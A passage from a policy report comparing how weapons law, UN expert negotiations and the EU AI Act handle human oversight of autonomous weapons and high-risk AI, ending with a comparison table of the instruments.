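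The missing words about predictability would have given evaluators the most to test. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" were unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as the ability to record, preserve and reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye called absolute predictability unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. The ICRC had described the testing and predictability requirements as essential to making human control meaningful.

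The change of word order worried several states. Portugal and Pakistan feared that the new wording, "control and human judgment", would allow a machine to do the controlling. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegation, which supported the change, replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require. Pakistan had earlier defined judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and control as the ability to act on that judgement by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. This distinction is useful to an evaluator whatever the word order, because a person can judge correctly and still lack the means to act.

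Participants in the same debate disagreed about what people should control. The ICRC said the law of war requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout an operation, because an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond. Israel held that people could exercise judgement through design, planning and the decision to activate. Bangladesh feared that indirect control would become "merely remote or procedural". The adopted wording is compatible with most of these national positions.

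Earlier drafts hadn't required a joint test of human and machine either. Under the December 2025 text, states "should" conduct realistic simulations, train operators, provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the section turned into binding law (*Box IV*, 2026). But a state could have carried out each measure separately, and the draft's clause on legal reviews referred only to the weapons, omitting the word "method" from Article 36. The ICRC acknowledged that the later measures on control set no threshold, such as a maximum area or duration.

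### What the Review Conference decided

The report then went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held from 16 to 21 November 2026. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Its decisions need consensus among 128 states, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed.

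Delegates gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the Stop Killer Robots coalition called it a diluted mandate. JURIST reports that the coalition had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The ICRC wants bans on weapons that target people, but these remain a proposal.

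Nothing changes immediately for evaluators. The group could still add a requirement to test operators and weapons together, and could use the deleted passages as a starting point. It would have to persuade the states that had those passages removed.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for the joint human-machine system between two organisations. The provider develops a high-risk AI system, such as a program for ranking job applicants, and the deployer uses it.

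Article 14 is about the provider's product, which must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in oversight measures where feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to take. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

Article 26 covers the deployer's staff and practices. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority" and the support they need. This resembles the Delft group's rule that responsibility should match authority and ability.

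The provider and the deployer of an AI system can each appear to do their part and still leave a human reviewer without enough time to catch mistakes. Suppose the provider of a hiring program finds that a reviewer needs three minutes to notice a mistaken score. The employer deploying it assigns one well-trained reviewer with full authority to reject the program's ranking, but sends her 400 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The provider's design works as described, and the employer has picked a suitable person. A regulator could argue that she lacks the necessary support, but might find out only after the program has rejected thousands of people.

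The Act specifies the number of reviewers in one case, the remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each reviewer accepts 60% of false matches, both will accept 36% of them if their errors are independent, but 60% if the same lookalikes fool both reviewers. The Act does not require anyone to measure how much the second reviewer helps.

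Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which covers the system, its technical documentation and the provider's quality management. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, providers do the assessment themselves. Outside bodies take part in assessing some biometric systems and many products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. The provider must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its purpose, and document how people will oversee it. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment, but replacing the person who oversees it doesn't.

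Article 14 still offers the best argument in the Act for testing people and the system together. A provider can hardly know that people can oversee a system effectively without watching some of them try. However, the article concerns whether the design makes oversight possible, and the assessment usually takes place before the deployer has chosen who will do it. A provider might satisfy an assessor with a clear screen, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, though Green's evidence gives little reason to think these would make oversight effective.

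The Act doesn't apply to AI systems insofar as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An image-recognition program sold only to an army is therefore exempt, but the Act covers the same program when a civilian police force uses it. The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under other EU safety laws.

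### Regulating the system as a system

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American law professors, gave the fullest legal argument against this division in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They note that lawmakers who worry about what an algorithm lacks, such as compassion or a sense of context, tend to add a person to supply it. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that a combination will have the strengths of both and to overlook the problems it creates, such as bad handovers and operators whose skills decay because the machine does most of the work. They conclude that the law should regulate the human and machine as one system, using lessons from human factors engineering.

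They also want lawmakers to specify the person's role, and they distinguish nine. A person may correct errors, keep things running in an emergency, justify a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, or be accountable. Others stand in for humanity in a decision, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or help people deal with the machine. Meeting Green's demand for evidence that oversight works requires knowing which role the person fills. For example, a test of speed would wrongly fail an operator whose role is to slow down an attack.

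Some roles can't be tested at all. An official's error rate doesn't show whether the official protected anyone's dignity. Roles can also conflict, since an official who listens patiently to applicants will correct fewer mistakes in a day. Lawmakers would have to choose between conflicting roles, and they often vote for a vague phrase such as "human oversight" because it lets them avoid choosing.

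It's also unclear who should answer for the joint system. The provider controls the screen, and the deployer controls the training and the workload, so holding either one responsible for the result would make it answer for something it can't fully control. The law could require them to share test results and assumptions, much as Congress required the FAA to check Boeing's assumptions about pilots. But a company that sells to 5,000 employers can't test its program with all their staff. Testing a representative sample of users would help, if employers then had to keep to the test conditions.

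General laws also can't be as detailed as rules for a single sector. The NRC can review a control room as a system because it regulates one kind of plant with a few kinds of operator. The AI Act covers hiring, exams, credit and many other uses, so its rules have to be general, and technical standards or sector regulators have to supply specific figures.

In weapons law, it is easier, at least in principle, to say who is responsible for how the crew and weapon perform together. The state that reviews the weapon also trains the crew, writes the procedures and is legally responsible for the attack, so it can't pass that responsibility to a customer. It could start requiring joint tests now without a new treaty, though it would still be judging its own work.

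| Instrument | Object | Stage | Must anyone show joint performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | A new "weapon, means or method of warfare" | Study, development, acquisition or adoption | No, although judging the expected use may require evidence of it |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The weapon's design and testing, with separate duties to train people | Before development, before fielding and after changes | Not as a separate finding, although typical users take part in operational tests |
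| UN expert group's report (not binding) | The weapon's capabilities, and human control over its use | Mainly use, with some measures over the weapon's life | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 and conformity assessment (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The AI system, its documentation and the provider's quality management | Before sale or first use, and after a substantial modification | Not explicitly, although the design must allow effective oversight |
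| EU AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | The deployer's staff and practices | During use | No, although overseers need competence, training, authority and support |
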